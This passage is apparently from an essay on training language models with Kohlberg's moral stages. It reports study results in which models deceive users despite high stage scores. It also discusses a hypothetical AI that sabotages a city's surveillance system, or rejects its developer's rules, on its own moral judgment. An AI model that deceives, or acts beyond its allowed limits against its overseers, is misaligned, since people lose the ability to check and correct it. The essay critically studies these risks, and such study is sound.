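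The case for starting moral training early is stronger than the case for following Kohlberg's order. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that models produced less undesirable text when feedback about the text was part of their training from the start than when it came only afterwards. This supports the advice in *Bounded Alignment* not to leave values until the end, although the method has no stages.

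Developers could also use Kohlberg's order of stages to decide how closely to supervise an agent, giving it more freedom as it passes harder tests. This is a sensible precaution, but it would be just as sensible if Kohlberg's theory were false.

Nobody seems to have tested a staged method of moral training against an unstaged control. In a simple experiment, researchers would train three copies of one model on the same examples, with the stages in Kohlberg's order for the first copy, in reverse for the second and shuffled for the third. Kohlberg's order would have helped only if the first copy behaved better than the others in situations unlike the training examples.

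### When the test becomes the target

A stage score is easier to raise than the quality it is supposed to measure. Endo's models learned from answers written to match a description of Stage 6, and reviewers then scored the models on how well they matched Stage 6. Every score rose, and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, gained 1.3 stages, the same as GPT-4o in Japanese. But the share of deceptive answers fell by 50 percentage points for GPT-4o and rose by 10 for Qwen3-0.6B.

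After training, GPT-4o had both the highest stage scores and the fewest deceptive answers, so the two measures aren't completely unrelated. But the models had nearly equal stage scores, all between 5.6 and 6.0, while their rates of deception ranged from 12.5 to 87.5 percent.

The Llama3 results fit the description of moral ventriloquism better than most of the evidence that Kasat and colleagues collected, because a separate test examined what the models would do. The test is extreme because its prompts explicitly permit deception, and a model that complies might be playing the role it was given. Still, Endo chose Stage 6 partly because he expected its principles to withstand such prompts, and in Llama3 they mostly didn't.

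Fine-tuning can change the style of a model's answers and little else. A developer who trains a model on Kohlberg's stages therefore needs to test behavior the training didn't target, such as whether the model deceives people when the prompt doesn't mention deception.

### Is postconventional reasoning a good goal?

If the training worked and a system actually reasoned at Kohlberg's Stage 6, it would put universal principles above the law when the two conflict. *Beyond Control* admits that this might seem controversial, but defends it because such a system would also put its principles above unethical instructions and its own survival.

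One of the training scenarios shows why people might still object. Kian, a programmer, discovers that his city's AI system is monitoring citizens and violating their privacy. He could exploit a flaw to disable the surveillance, but this might put many people in danger. A person in Kian's position might be right to do it, but an AI agent with the same access and a firm belief in privacy might do it too, without anyone having checked its judgment or agreed to the risk.

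Defenders can reply that postconventional reasoning includes respect for fair procedures. A Stage 5 reasoner tries to change an unjust law by democratic means, and Rest's group required moral ideals to be open to criticism. Martin Luther King argued that anyone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. An agent that secretly disabled a city's security system would fail all these standards. In Goertzel and Bugaj's scheme, the most advanced systems are also humble about their own moral intuitions.

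This is a reasonable reading of the theory, but it leaves the system to decide which procedures are fair. A system that took the idea of a social contract seriously might notice that it had never agreed to its developer's rules. Its mistakes could also spread further than a person's, because many copies of a model could misjudge the same law at once.

Simple obedience isn't safe either. In Endo's test, the original GPT-4o went along with the deceptive requests about half the time, and an obedient system behaves only as well as the people instructing it. Goertzel and Pitt didn't want to rely on moral education alone, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse it, and a system with human-like motives might do the same. They recommended giving AGI systems explicit and relatively stable top-level goals, even though human minds don't work that way.

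Developers could also separate the reasons a system may consider from the actions it may take. They could allow an agent in Kian's city to refuse to help with the surveillance, explain its objection and report the matter to someone with the authority to stop it, but not to sabotage the surveillance system. A stage test couldn't show whether the agent would keep to that limit, because the agent could give the same Stage 6 reason for refusing as for sabotage.
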